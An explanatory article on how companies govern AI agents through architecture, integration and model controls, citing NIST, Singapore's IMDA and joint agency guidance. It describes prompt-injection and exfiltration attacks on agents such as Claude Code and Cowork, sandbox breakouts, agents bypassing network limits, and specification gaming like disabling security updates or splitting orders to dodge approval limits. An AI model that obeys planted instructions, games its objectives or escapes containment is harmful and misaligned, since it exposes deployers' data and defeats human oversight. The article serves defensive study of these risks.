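# Enterprise governance of AI agents: how companies use architecture, integration and model controls to keep agents safe

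## What is an enterprise AI agent, and how can it cause harm?

Enterprise governance of AI agents is the set of technical limits, rules and assigned duties a company uses to control its AI agents. An AI agent is software in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. A tool is a function that reads or changes something outside the model, such as a database query or a payment. A chatbot can draft a refund letter, but a person still has to send it and pay the refund. An agent with email and payment tools can do both, so an error in the model's output can become an error in the company's accounts.

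Definitions of an AI agent differ in their details. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives it tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that there is no settled definition. It adds that in most agents companies use, fixed rules govern part of the work and the model decides the rest.

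Large companies have adopted agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, in which 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Respondents were describing their own employers, and McKinsey sells advice on AI. A central bank's figures suggest lower use in the wider economy. *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) found that 67% of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI early in the year, and that a quarter of those used "coding tools, AI agents, etc." That is about one firm in six, including firms that have a coding tool but no agent.

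### How a request becomes a chain of tool calls

Dayos, a Singapore software company whose case is described by IMDA, uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. An employee files a ticket, for example to request a password reset or report a broken connection between two systems. The agent reads the ticket, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

The Singapore framework divides an agent into eight components, and a ticket agent of this kind uses all of them. The model reads and produces text. Its instructions, usually a "system prompt" that the builder writes in plain language, set its role and the limits on its behaviour. Memory holds information from earlier exchanges or from company documents. Planning and reasoning is the model's ability to break a task into steps. Tools connect the agent to the systems where the work happens, and protocols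 standardise those connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, is a common standard for linking agents to tools and data sources. The last two components are for safety and reliability. Controls limit what the agent may do, through access restrictions, automatic checks and human approvals, while logging and monitoring record what it did.

Suppose a ticket reports that the payroll system no longer sends data to the accounting system. In outline, the work then runs like this:

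1. The agent's software sends the model its instructions, the text of the ticket and a description of each available tool.
2. The model replies with a request to call the log-reading tool on the payroll connection.
3. The software runs the call and adds the result, perhaps an error about an expired credential, to the text in front of the model.
4. The model requests another call, this time to the accounting system, to see whether the credential really has expired.
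5. The cycle repeats until the model writes a diagnosis and proposes a fix.

At Dayos a qualified engineer must approve a fix of this type before anything runs.

The model never accesses the payroll system directly in this sequence. It writes text that names a tool and its inputs, and other software carries out the call or declines to. Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026) build their design on this division in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*. They confine the model to inference and selecting the next step, and leave access control, document retrieval and the execution of actions to conventional software. In their words, "Requesting an action is distinct from being authorized to perform it." A company can place limits between the request and its execution that hold whatever the model writes.

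### Action space and autonomy

Two agents with the same model can differ enormously in what they are able to do, and in how much they decide alone. An agent's action space is everything it is able to do, given its tools and the permissions on them. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach its goal, without human involvement. IMDA illustrates the difference with a software engineering agent:

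| | Narrow action space | Wide action space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to open one; cannot write files or go online | Browses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step or along a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot change files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes and tests code, and deploys it on its own |

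Small technical choices can change where an agent falls in this table. Write access to a database widens an agent's action space far more than read access does. A "computer use" agent, which operates a screen, mouse and keyboard, can in principle do whatever a person could do at the same machine, without its builder having to define a separate tool for each action.

An agent's autonomy depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The Singapore framework describes four levels of involvement. Under "agent proposes, human operates", a person reviews and approves every action. Under "agent and human collaborate", the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the person can pause it or take over at any time. Under "agent operates, human approves", the agent stops only at critical steps or failures, such as before deleting a database or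 making a payment above a set amount. Under "agent operates, human observes", the agent completes the task without asking, though people may audit its actions later.

A company can give one agent different levels of autonomy for different tasks. Dayos's agent closes low-risk, reversible tickets, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. The employee who filed the ticket confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, including failed connections, the agent investigates freely but needs an engineer's approval to act. It does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releasing new software into live use.

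Broadly, an agent's action space determines how severe a failure can be, and its autonomy affects how likely a failure is. IMDA's risk factors follow this pattern. Access to sensitive data, permission to modify it and actions that are hard to reverse increase severity, while greater autonomy increases probability. Access to external systems increases both, because the agent can damage those systems or leak data to them, and whatever it reads there may bring in an attack.

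### Prompt injection, the confused deputy and least privilege

Such attacks are possible because a language model receives its instructions, the user's request and the results of its tool calls as the same kind of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that the technology does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Developers can label the data or train the model to prioritize instructions, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying system lacks.

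Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve the candidate for interview. The system may follow that instruction instead of reading it as part of the CV.

The more tools an agent has, the more an attacker can gain by hijacking it. NIST calls it "agent hijacking" when malicious instructions in the data an agent takes in lead it to take harmful actions. Six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote joint guidance on agents in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, as the guidance is titled, describes phishing emails that cause an email-monitoring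 agent to download malware. The sender needs only an address that the agent monitors, not a password or existing access to the company's network.

Prompt injection is one way to create a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone manipulates into using its authority to do what they could not do directly. An agent can also become one without any hidden text. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. The employee isn't allowed to delete the logs, but the agent is, and the system doesn't check on whose behalf it is acting. NCSC calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", which suggests that companies should plan for this kind of misuse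 rather than expect to eliminate it.

The main precaution against the consequences is least privilege, which means giving each component only the permissions its task needs. A calendar assistant that arranges meetings for one employee should see only that employee's calendar. The six agencies cite a bot with access to everyone's meeting data as a typical lapse. If the patching agent had been able to write only to the folders that patches change, the request about the firewall logs would have failed, no matter how persuasively it was worded.

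The rule is much older than AI agents, and applying it to them takes some rethinking. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement among respondents to NIST's request that fundamental security principles remain relevant but need adapting. For example, a conventional program does the same few things every day, so an administrator can list the permissions it needs. An agent's needs change with each request, but IMDA points out that current authorisation systems typically work with fixed, predefined scopes.

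### Where the weaknesses lie and what sets off the harm

Excessive permissions are only one weakness among several. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies sort the security risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent holds more access than its task requires, or when an attacker steals or imitates its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up, such as a third-party component that nobody vetted or a permission that the system checks at start-up and never again.
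- Behaviour risks cover agents that act in ways their developers did not expect, whether or not someone has manipulated them.
- Structural risks come from the links among agents, tools and outside systems, through which a single fault can spread.
- Accountability risks arise when long chains of decisions and scattered logs make it hard to establish what caused an action and who answers for it.

A single incident can fall into several of these categories. In one hypothetical example from the guidance, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's authority to alter contracts and approve payments. The excess access is a privilege risk, and the weak tool is a structural risk. The logs show a trusted agent at work, so the company notices the attack late, which is an accountability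 failure.

The five categories describe where a system is weak. It also helps to distinguish what triggers the harm, which can be an attacker, a model error, or a model that pursues its task in a way nobody wanted.

An attacker may inject instructions, steal an agent's credentials, corrupt a model's training data or plant a backdoor in the model. The attacker is usually an outsider but can be an insider, like the employee with the firewall logs.

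An agent can cause harm without an attacker if its model makes a mistake. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain agent that makes up an inventory figure. Later steps rely on this figure, and the company orders far too much or far too little stock. The agent's speed makes this worse, because it can complete many more steps before anyone checks its work.

An agent can cause harm without making an ordinary mistake, by pursuing its task in an unwanted way. The six agencies describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require restarts. Uptime rises, but the system becomes easier to attack. Researchers call this specification gaming. A better model should make fewer errors, such as inventing inventory figures, but it may not game its instructions less, because a more capable model may find more shortcuts. NIST lists specification gaming and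 the pursuit of "misaligned objectives" as security risks of models that no attacker has compromised. Several agents can also produce this kind of result together. IMDA raises the possibility that pricing agents at rival companies, each watching the others' prices, could settle on higher prices without being told to collude.

An agent might delete a customer database because it followed hostile instructions in incoming text, misread a request, or decided that deletion was the quickest way to free up storage. A filter that searches incoming text for hostile instructions can help only in the first case. Withholding permission to delete works in all three, but the agent then cannot delete anything when it should.

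### Who can control what

Several parties affect how an agent behaves. The model developer trains the language model. A platform provider offers the service where others build and run agents, and an application builder combines the model, instructions and tools into a working product. The deployer is the company that puts the agent into use, and the user is the person who gives it tasks or relies on its output. Other suppliers often provide the tools and MCP servers that the agent calls.

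One company can hold several of these roles. Dayos built its ticket agent on its own platform and uses it on its own tickets. A company that switches on an agent inside a vendor's human resources software is only the deployer, and can see much less of how the agent works or where its data goes. Deployers also usually did not train the model and cannot retrain it. IMDA nevertheless holds that deployers, and the people who oversee the agents, remain accountable for what the agents do.

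Enterprise governance uses three kinds of control. Architectural controls are limits that the surrounding software enforces regardless of what the model outputs. If a ticket agent's software has no function for changing security settings, no wording in a ticket can make the agent change them through that software. Integration controls determine which systems an agent may connect to, under which identity and with which rights. For example, the same agent might log in to the payroll system with its own account, which can only read error logs. Model controls act on the model's behaviour. They include the developer's safety training, a system prompt with instructions to refuse certain requests, and a separate program, called a classifier, that screens inputs or outputs for signs of trouble.

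NIST groups controls slightly differently, into model-level controls, system-level controls and human oversight, and it places prompt engineering at the system level. But for a deployer, the system prompt belongs with the model controls, because it works only if the model follows it. IMDA similarly distinguishes rules that the system enforces from safeguards that exist only in the prompt.

Human oversight is part of all three groups. An administrator decides which rights the agent's account receives, an engineer approves a proposed fix before the software runs it, and a reviewer who reads the logs may find that the system prompt needs rewriting.

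## Why is agent safety treated as a matter of the whole system rather than the model alone?

Many security researchers argue that a company should expect even the best model to do the wrong thing sometimes, and should build the surrounding software so that little damage follows when it does. They think it would be a mistake to rely on model controls alone, by buying the best-behaved model available, writing a careful system prompt and giving the agent whatever access its work might need. Their reasoning comes from computer security and the study of industrial accidents, two fields much older than language models.

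### Origins in computer security and safety engineering

By the 1970s many people were sharing one computer, and its designers had to stop them from reading or altering each other's information. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for doing so. One is least privilege, and another is complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up and maintenance. A third is fail-safe defaults, which means the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. None of these principles relies on the requesting program to behave well.

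Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why testing cannot prove that a system is secure. A secure system has to prevent every unauthorised act, and proving that it does would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat. The same difficulty applies to a language model that has resisted every attack tried on it so far.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". This is a difficulty for making agents safe through the surrounding system, because that approach depends heavily on complete mediation.

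Safety engineers reached a similar view by studying accidents. The engineer Nancy Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World*, "Safety is a system property, not a component property" (quoted in the blog post *System safety engineering*, 2014). She holds that accidents usually come from several events together and from unintended interactions among parts, and rarely from the failure of a single part. For example, the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software worked well on that rocket. Engineers reused it on the Ariane 5, whose flight path produced numbers the old code could not handle, and the first Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996.

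Safety engineers judge a product in the setting where people will use it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it needs a limit on the force it can apply to frail residents, while in a factory the most important precaution may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near. The paper contrasts this "downstream" approach with the "upstream" work of AI developers, who mostly assess what a model can do before anyone has decided how it will be used.

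In March 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the argument to language models in *AI safety is not a model property*. They point out that a phishing email is itself an ordinary email, which may say that a deadline is near and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The malicious content is in the attachment, which isn't shown to the model that writes the email. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email would be to have it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly sit outside the model, for example in the scanners that check incoming mail.

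Their essay is mainly about people who misuse a model, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They also allow exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used and which a model should refuse to produce.

But an agent can lack context in the same way. The AI developer Anthropic describes a test of its coding agent, Claude Code, in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026). A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt told the agent to read a file of cloud passwords and send the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the agent's legitimate user, so the model had little reason to treat it as an attack. A block on outgoing traffic to unknown addresses would have stopped the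 theft however the model interpreted the request.

The AI policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had overstated a good point. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that telling which takes skill, so blanket statements either way do not help. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor never call model training useless. They still differ on whether to put defences outside the model by default or decide case by case. Deployers usually cannot retrain the model, so they can often add defences only outside it.

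### The model as an untrusted component

The fullest argument for securing the whole system around an agent is *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, the security company Gray Swan AI, three American universities and the security blog Embrace The Red. They propose that companies treat the model the way an operating system treats programs. The operating system gives each program access to certain files and connections and blocks the rest, without trying to work out whether the program is malicious.

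Calling a model "untrusted" in this sense means that the researchers make no assumption either way about whether it has bad objectives, hidden backdoors or a vulnerability to hostile instructions. They want a security argument that holds for any model within the same limits, so that a company could replace its model without redoing the argument.

The system's security still depends on some parts working correctly, and security engineers call these parts the trusted computing base. For an agent, they are the host operating system, the software that isolates the agent, the written policy on what the agent may do, and the reference monitor, a component outside the model that checks every requested action against that policy before it runs. In the IT ticket agent described earlier, the trusted computing base would include the software that carries out or declines each tool call and the rules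 that software applies. It would exclude the model, the text of the tickets and, in general, whatever the tools return. The researchers advise keeping the trusted computing base small because an attacker might exploit any line of code in it.

A system prompt is a model control, so it does not count as a policy here. Using a second language model to approve or reject the first one's actions is also a problem, because the second model becomes part of the trusted computing base and its decisions are just as hard to predict.

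*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* names five principles for such a system and applies them to eleven published attacks on commercial AI products. The counts below come from adding up its table of attacks and principles, and one attack can violate several principles.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that broke it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secure information flow** | Sensitive data must not reach places the policy does not allow, even by an indirect route | 11 of 11 | ChatGPT's Mac app loaded an invisible image whose web address carried the user's conversations to an attacker |
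| **Least privilege** | Each component has only the permissions its task needs | 6 of 11 | The coding agent Devin had a testing tool that could put its entire file system on the public internet |
| **Complete mediation** | The reference monitor checks every request, with no way round | 3 of 11 | Encoded text slipped past DeepSeek's input filter and ran as a script in the victim's browser |
| **Tamper resistance** | Nobody can use the agent to alter the trusted computing base | 2 of 11 | The coding agent Amp could edit its own settings and add commands to the list that ran without approval |
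| **Human weak link** | The design allows for mistakes by users, administrators and developers | 2 of 11 | A web page led a screen-operating agent to paste a malicious command into a terminal |

In an earlier attack on Claude Code, a single gap defeated a reasonable set of precautions. The agent needed a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for `ping`, a harmless-looking command that tests whether another computer responds. An attacker hid instructions in a code file that led the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and then ping a web address containing those keys. The developer's computer sent a request to look up the address, which delivered the keys to the attacker's server. The model could have prevented this by ignoring the instructions. A rule that blocked the agent's access to the settings file, or one that blocked lookups of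 unknown addresses, could also have prevented it, even if nothing had detected the attack.

The table was made after the attacks. The researchers did not build any of the defences they describe or test one against the eleven attacks, and they say only that the principles, "if realized, could have prevented these attacks". The sample is also narrow, since ten of the attacks come from Embrace The Red. All eleven involve an outside attacker, so they show little about agents that go wrong without being attacked.

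The sorting is also loose. The attack on the code editor Cursor required a developer to switch off the approval prompts first, which sounds like a human weak link, but the table does not mark it as one. For three of the attacks, the written descriptions and the table list different principles. A count based on the descriptions still puts information flow first with eleven attacks, followed by least privilege with seven, complete mediation with four, tamper resistance with three and the human weak link with one.

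That result is less encouraging than it looks, because nearly every attack that steals data breaks a rule about where data may go, so a high count was likely. Secure information flow is also among the hardest of the five principles to apply to an agent. A language model mixes everything it reads, so the surrounding software cannot tell which source a given sentence of output came from. If the software takes the safe course and treats all output as being as sensitive as the most sensitive input, the agent can soon send almost nothing to anyone. The researchers list this as an open problem in the field.

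### How small failure rates add up

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a good model may not be enough. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 outside documents a day, one document in 1,000 carries an attack, and the model resists 99% of attacks. The agent then meets one attack a day, and the expected number of successful attacks in a year is

1,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 365 = 3.65

A company with 200 such agents should expect 730 successful attacks a year. Each agent has about a 2.6% chance (0.99 to the power of 365) of getting through the year without one.

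A successful attack here means only that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The harm that follows depends on the agent's permissions. To steal data, the attacker needs an agent that can both read sensitive data and send it out of the company. If the company limits that combination to 5% of its agents, ten of the 200, then about 36 of the 730 successful attacks could end in theft. The other 694 or so could still corrupt a record or mislead an employee, but they could not steal data.

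| Share of attacks the model resists | Agents that can both read sensitive data and send it out | Successful attacks a year | Successes that could leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | All 200 | 730 | 730 |
| 99% | 10 | 730 | 36.5 |
| 99.95% | All 200 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| 99.95% | 10 | 36.5 | 1.8 |

Taking one of the two permissions away from 190 of the 200 agents reduces the risk of data theft as much as using a model that fails one-twentieth as often. If a company takes both measures, the reductions multiply. But some jobs need both permissions, so the restriction limits what the 190 agents can do, and attackers may concentrate on the other ten.

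The 99% is the least reliable number in the example, because attackers look for wording that defeats the model. A valve that sticks once in 100 uses will keep sticking at about that rate, since nobody is searching for the exact pressure that jams it. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times against a model that resists 99% of attacks would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In one benchmark that Anthropic cites, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

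An attacker who finds a text that works can also send it to every agent that runs on the same model. Safety engineers call this a common mode failure, and McDermid and colleagues suggest using the concept to judge how strong AI safeguards are. Suppose one attack in ten uses such a text and works half the time. The yearly total of successful attacks on the 200 agents then rises from 730 to about 4,300. If the attacks are spread evenly across the agents, the limit on permissions still keeps 95% of those from becoming data thefts, because no text can make the surrounding software grant a permission that the agent does not have.

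### Could better models make this unnecessary?

Models have become much harder to hijack, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that they should not be the only line of defence. The paper accepts that model defences can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that controls around the model take engineering effort and can make agents slower and less useful. However, instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model that has to infer what it may do will sometimes infer wrongly. Its behaviour can also vary from one run to the next, and an attacker can keep changing the input until the model fails.

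To cut the invented company's successful attacks from 730 a year to fewer than one in ten years, the model would have to resist about 99.9999% of attacks. To be 95% sure that it did, a tester would need to run some three million attacks without a single success, and the result would hold only for attacks like those in the test. A far less reliable model may be good enough for an agent that can do little harm, so the argument applies mainly to agents with wide access.

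Better models do not eliminate specification gaming either. Anthropic reports that Claude models have broken out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, to finish a task.

### Can software contain a capable model?

System controls may not contain a model for long if it can break out of a sandbox. Companies often isolate risky software in a virtual machine, a program that imitates a separate computer. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a tester who tested the model GPT 5.6-Cyber against a virtual machine and concluded that an off-the-shelf one "is not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent".

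The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), adds that separate sandboxes may not keep agents apart. Agents in different sandboxes found they could leave each other instructions in a shared store of software packages, and the instructions changed the recipients' behavior. Green thinks a hijacking could spread the same way between agents that share email or documents, like a computer worm.

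*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar failure, in which OpenAI's agents used a shared package service to bypass network limits and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The researchers do not see this as proof that containment cannot work, because the agents' network access was never fully mediated. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct connections, but the package service could still make requests on their behalf.

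This reply is hard to refute, perhaps too hard, because almost any breakout will look afterwards like an incomplete application of the principles. A company needs to know whether it can build a boundary without such gaps, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. Complete mediation was still not widely used in ordinary software in 2012, when Smith reviewed its record. The researchers also admit that sound containment is difficult to build and check, particularly when it depends on large general-purpose services.

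With explicit rules, a company can see which rule blocked an action, check the rules against a specification, and tighten them without losing any earlier prohibition, as long as the software enforces them correctly. Training a model further doesn't offer the same assurance, because a change that fixes one behaviour may disturb another.

### Rules that cannot be written, and harm by permitted actions

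The prohibitions companies care about most are often the hardest to turn into rules. An employee can understand "do not share sensitive data" or "do not take harmful actions", but no formal policy language can define "sensitive" or "harmful" in general, because the meaning depends on the situation. A company can write a narrower rule, such as one that bars sending anything from the payroll database to an outside address. That rule would stop an agent from sending an employee their own payslip at a private email address, and it would also miss a salary that someone had copied into a meeting note.

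One possible solution is to have a language model translate ordinary instructions into formal rules for the reference monitor to enforce. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* favours this approach but describes it as unsolved. Nobody has a reliable way to check that the rules match what the instructions meant, and the monitor will enforce a rule even if it is wrong. The rules may also have to change with each request, as the agent's permissions do.

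An agent can also do damage without breaking any rule. Anthropic describes a flaw of this kind in Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer. The agent could send data only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and the key to an attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account, and the filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed the flaw by letting the agent reach that address only with the credential issued for its own session.

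The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, draws the same distinction in discussing a gym's booking agent. It says the agent's permissions limited which booking function it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. Isolation limits what an agent can reach, but a company also needs separate rules for what the agent may do there.

More detailed rules can't prevent every error. The supply chain agent in Singapore's guidance, which made up an inventory figure, was authorized to order stock. A spending cap would limit the loss, but any permission that allows a sensible order also allows a foolish one of the same size. For errors like this, a company depends on the quality of the model and on people who check its work.

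The researchers focus on the point at which an agent acts. They want prohibited actions blocked whether the cause is an attacker, an error or a model with bad objectives. They do not try to prevent false statements, flattery or deception by models, or address wider questions about whether AI threatens human survival. They also do not promise that a policy will match what the company wanted. A company that adopted all five principles could still have an agent that gives customers wrong advice while staying within its permissions.

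### Models as insider risks

Some business leaders have reached the same position by comparing models to employees. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, an essay posted on X in October, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella (2026) proposes that companies treat advanced models as they treat powerful insiders. He reasons that anyone capable who has access to important systems can make a mistake or fall under someone else's control, and he does not claim that models are malicious. Companies already manage this risk with people by giving each person an identity, limiting their privileges, logging what they do and setting boundaries.

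Nadella turns this into seven principles. A company should not depend on a single model for an important outcome or let a model verify its own work. Every meaningful action should leave a human-readable record that nobody can alter. The company should test the whole system continuously, decide for itself what a model may access, and audit the results without relying on the model being audited. It should contain each model from the start as if it were already compromised, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. After a failure, the company should promptly tell the people affected.

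Nadella's essay also sets a requirement for the model itself. He calls it non-negotiable that people can read a model's reasoning, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to make that reasoning reliably faithful. The company that trains the model has to meet this requirement, because a deployer cannot.

*Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that Nadella made the case again to a business audience in Sydney in November. Neely, who advises companies on AI, uses a banking analogy. A brilliant analyst does not get signing rights on the treasury account, because how much authority someone should have is a separate question from how able they are.

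Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells cloud, identity and security products that companies would use to follow it. Smaller vendors have a similar interest. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, by Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) at the software company SuperAgentX AI, describes enterprise AI governance as a problem of system architecture as well as model safety, and proposes an architecture to solve it. But the view does not depend on these vendors' claims, because Anthropic, which has reason to praise its own models, also writes that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective".

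The threat of losing their job or going to prison deters many employees from abusing access that the company's systems would allow. A company cannot count on either threat to restrain an agent, so it has less reason to give an agent permissions it doesn't need, even ones that it might safely leave with a trusted employee.

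## What does a company's governance framework for agents contain?

A governance framework sets out which tasks a company will give to agents, who is responsible for each agent, and which checks an agent must pass before and after it starts work. Restricting an agent's permissions is a technical job, but the framework assigns people to decide what the restrictions should be, notice when they fail, and switch the agent off when the company no longer needs it. Governments, standards bodies and software companies have published frameworks that a company can adapt.

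### The main published frameworks

The fullest framework written for deployers is Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which IMDA revised in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. It has four parts: assessing and limiting the risks in advance, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and preparing users to work with agents responsibly. The bank OCBC, the drug maker MSD, Tencent and others contributed case studies, which show how companies apply a framework. Some report savings in time or money, but none gives an error rate or a count of incidents, so they are weak evidence that the framework works.

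The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies is closer to a security checklist. It groups its recommendations by stage (designing, developing, deploying and operating agents) and lists the intended readers for each stage. The agencies want companies to manage agents within their existing cyber security programme instead of setting up a separate one. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since dropping a low-value process may carry less risk than automating it.

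The United States has no finished counterpart yet. In February 2026, NIST promised work on industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agents' security and identity in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. By early December the results were mostly preparatory. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on agent identity. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents, which is open for comment until December 18. NIST is also developing "overlays" that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses, including one overlay for single agents and one for groups of agents.

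Readers of these documents will see the term "SI agents". A White House order of September 29 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey in *AI by any other name?*.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers AI management in general. It requires a company to have an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that the company meets these requirements. The certificate covers the management system, so it does not show that any particular agent is safe.

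The security foundation OWASP publishes a narrower document, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. The risks it lists include hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities, poisoned memory and failures that spread from one agent to another. A company can use the list to check its risk assessment for gaps, but the list does not cover who should be responsible.

Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* describes how the company governs agents internally. The IT department lets employees build their own agents and applies more scrutiny as the agents become more powerful or reach more people. The account describes procedures in detail and lists measures such as the number of agents in compliance and the time taken to fix a violation, but it gives no figures for these measures. It also promotes Microsoft products throughout.

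The documents differ in emphasis, but much of their content overlaps. An invented example shows how the parts fit together. A manufacturer wants to use a vendor's agent to buy office supplies and spare parts. The agent would read employees' requests, compare prices from approved suppliers, place orders and pay invoices. The company places 600 such orders a month, including 480 that are for less than $1,000 each and average $250.

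### Choosing the task and its risk level

A company first decides whether to use an agent for the task. IMDA points out that a fixed workflow may serve better. If an agent suits the task, the company weighs how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. IMDA asks companies to consider the agent's permissions and autonomy, how much error the business can tolerate, how complicated the task is, and how much a deployer can see of an agent that someone else operates. It also recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every route untrusted data could take through the system. In the manufacturer's case, one route runs from a supplier's emailed invoice, through the agent, to the payment system.

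Companies sort the results into tiers in different ways. Before its IT ticket agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The score determined how much the agent could do alone. MSD grades each agent on five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle go through an AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the company's system architects. MSD is building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and will not enable the highest levels until that software is in place.

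Microsoft sorts agents mainly by which tool an employee uses to build them and how widely the employee wants to share them. An agent that only retrieves information needs no review. An employee can share some agents that perform tasks with up to ten people, but listing a custom agent in the company-wide catalogue requires reviews of security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI.

Microsoft's method is quick to apply across a large workforce but coarse. Some of the agents that need no review can read external websites, where an attacker may have hidden instructions. Microsoft accepts this risk because these agents cannot take actions and can access only the data their creator can.

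The manufacturer follows Dayos in sorting actions because its agent's tasks vary widely in risk. The company can return unneeded gloves, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster.

| Action | What the agent may do | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|
| **Compare prices** | Acts alone | A buyer checks a sample each week |
| **Order for less than $1,000 from an approved supplier** | Acts alone, up to $8,000 a day in total | A buyer checks a sample each week |
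| **Order for $1,000 to $10,000** | Prepares the order | A buyer approves it |
| **Order for more than $10,000** | Prepares a comparison of quotes | The head of procurement decides and a buyer places the order |
| **Pay an invoice for less than $1,000** | Pays if the order, delivery and invoice match, up to $8,000 a day in total | Warehouse staff confirm the delivery |
| **Pay a larger invoice** | Prepares the payment | A finance officer releases it |
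| **Add a supplier, change bank details or alter a contract** | Has no access | Staff do this without the agent |

### Limits on tools, data and money

As IMDA recommends, the manufacturer builds the table's thresholds into its purchasing and payment systems instead of relying on the agent's prompt.

The daily limits matter as much as the limits on single orders because an agent works fast. 500 mistaken orders of $999 would commit the company to almost $500,000 without any needing approval. The 480 small orders cost about $120,000 a month, or $6,000 on each of 20 working days. A daily limit of $8,000 leaves room for busy days and caps the loss from a runaway agent. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, sets its payroll agent's limit similarly. Before each monthly run, the company declares a maximum transfer equal to total base salaries plus a margin.

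Thresholds also create an incentive to get round them. An agent told to fill requests quickly might split a $3,000 order into four orders of $750, which nobody has to approve. The purchasing system should therefore add up all orders to the same supplier over, say, seven days before it applies the $1,000 limit.

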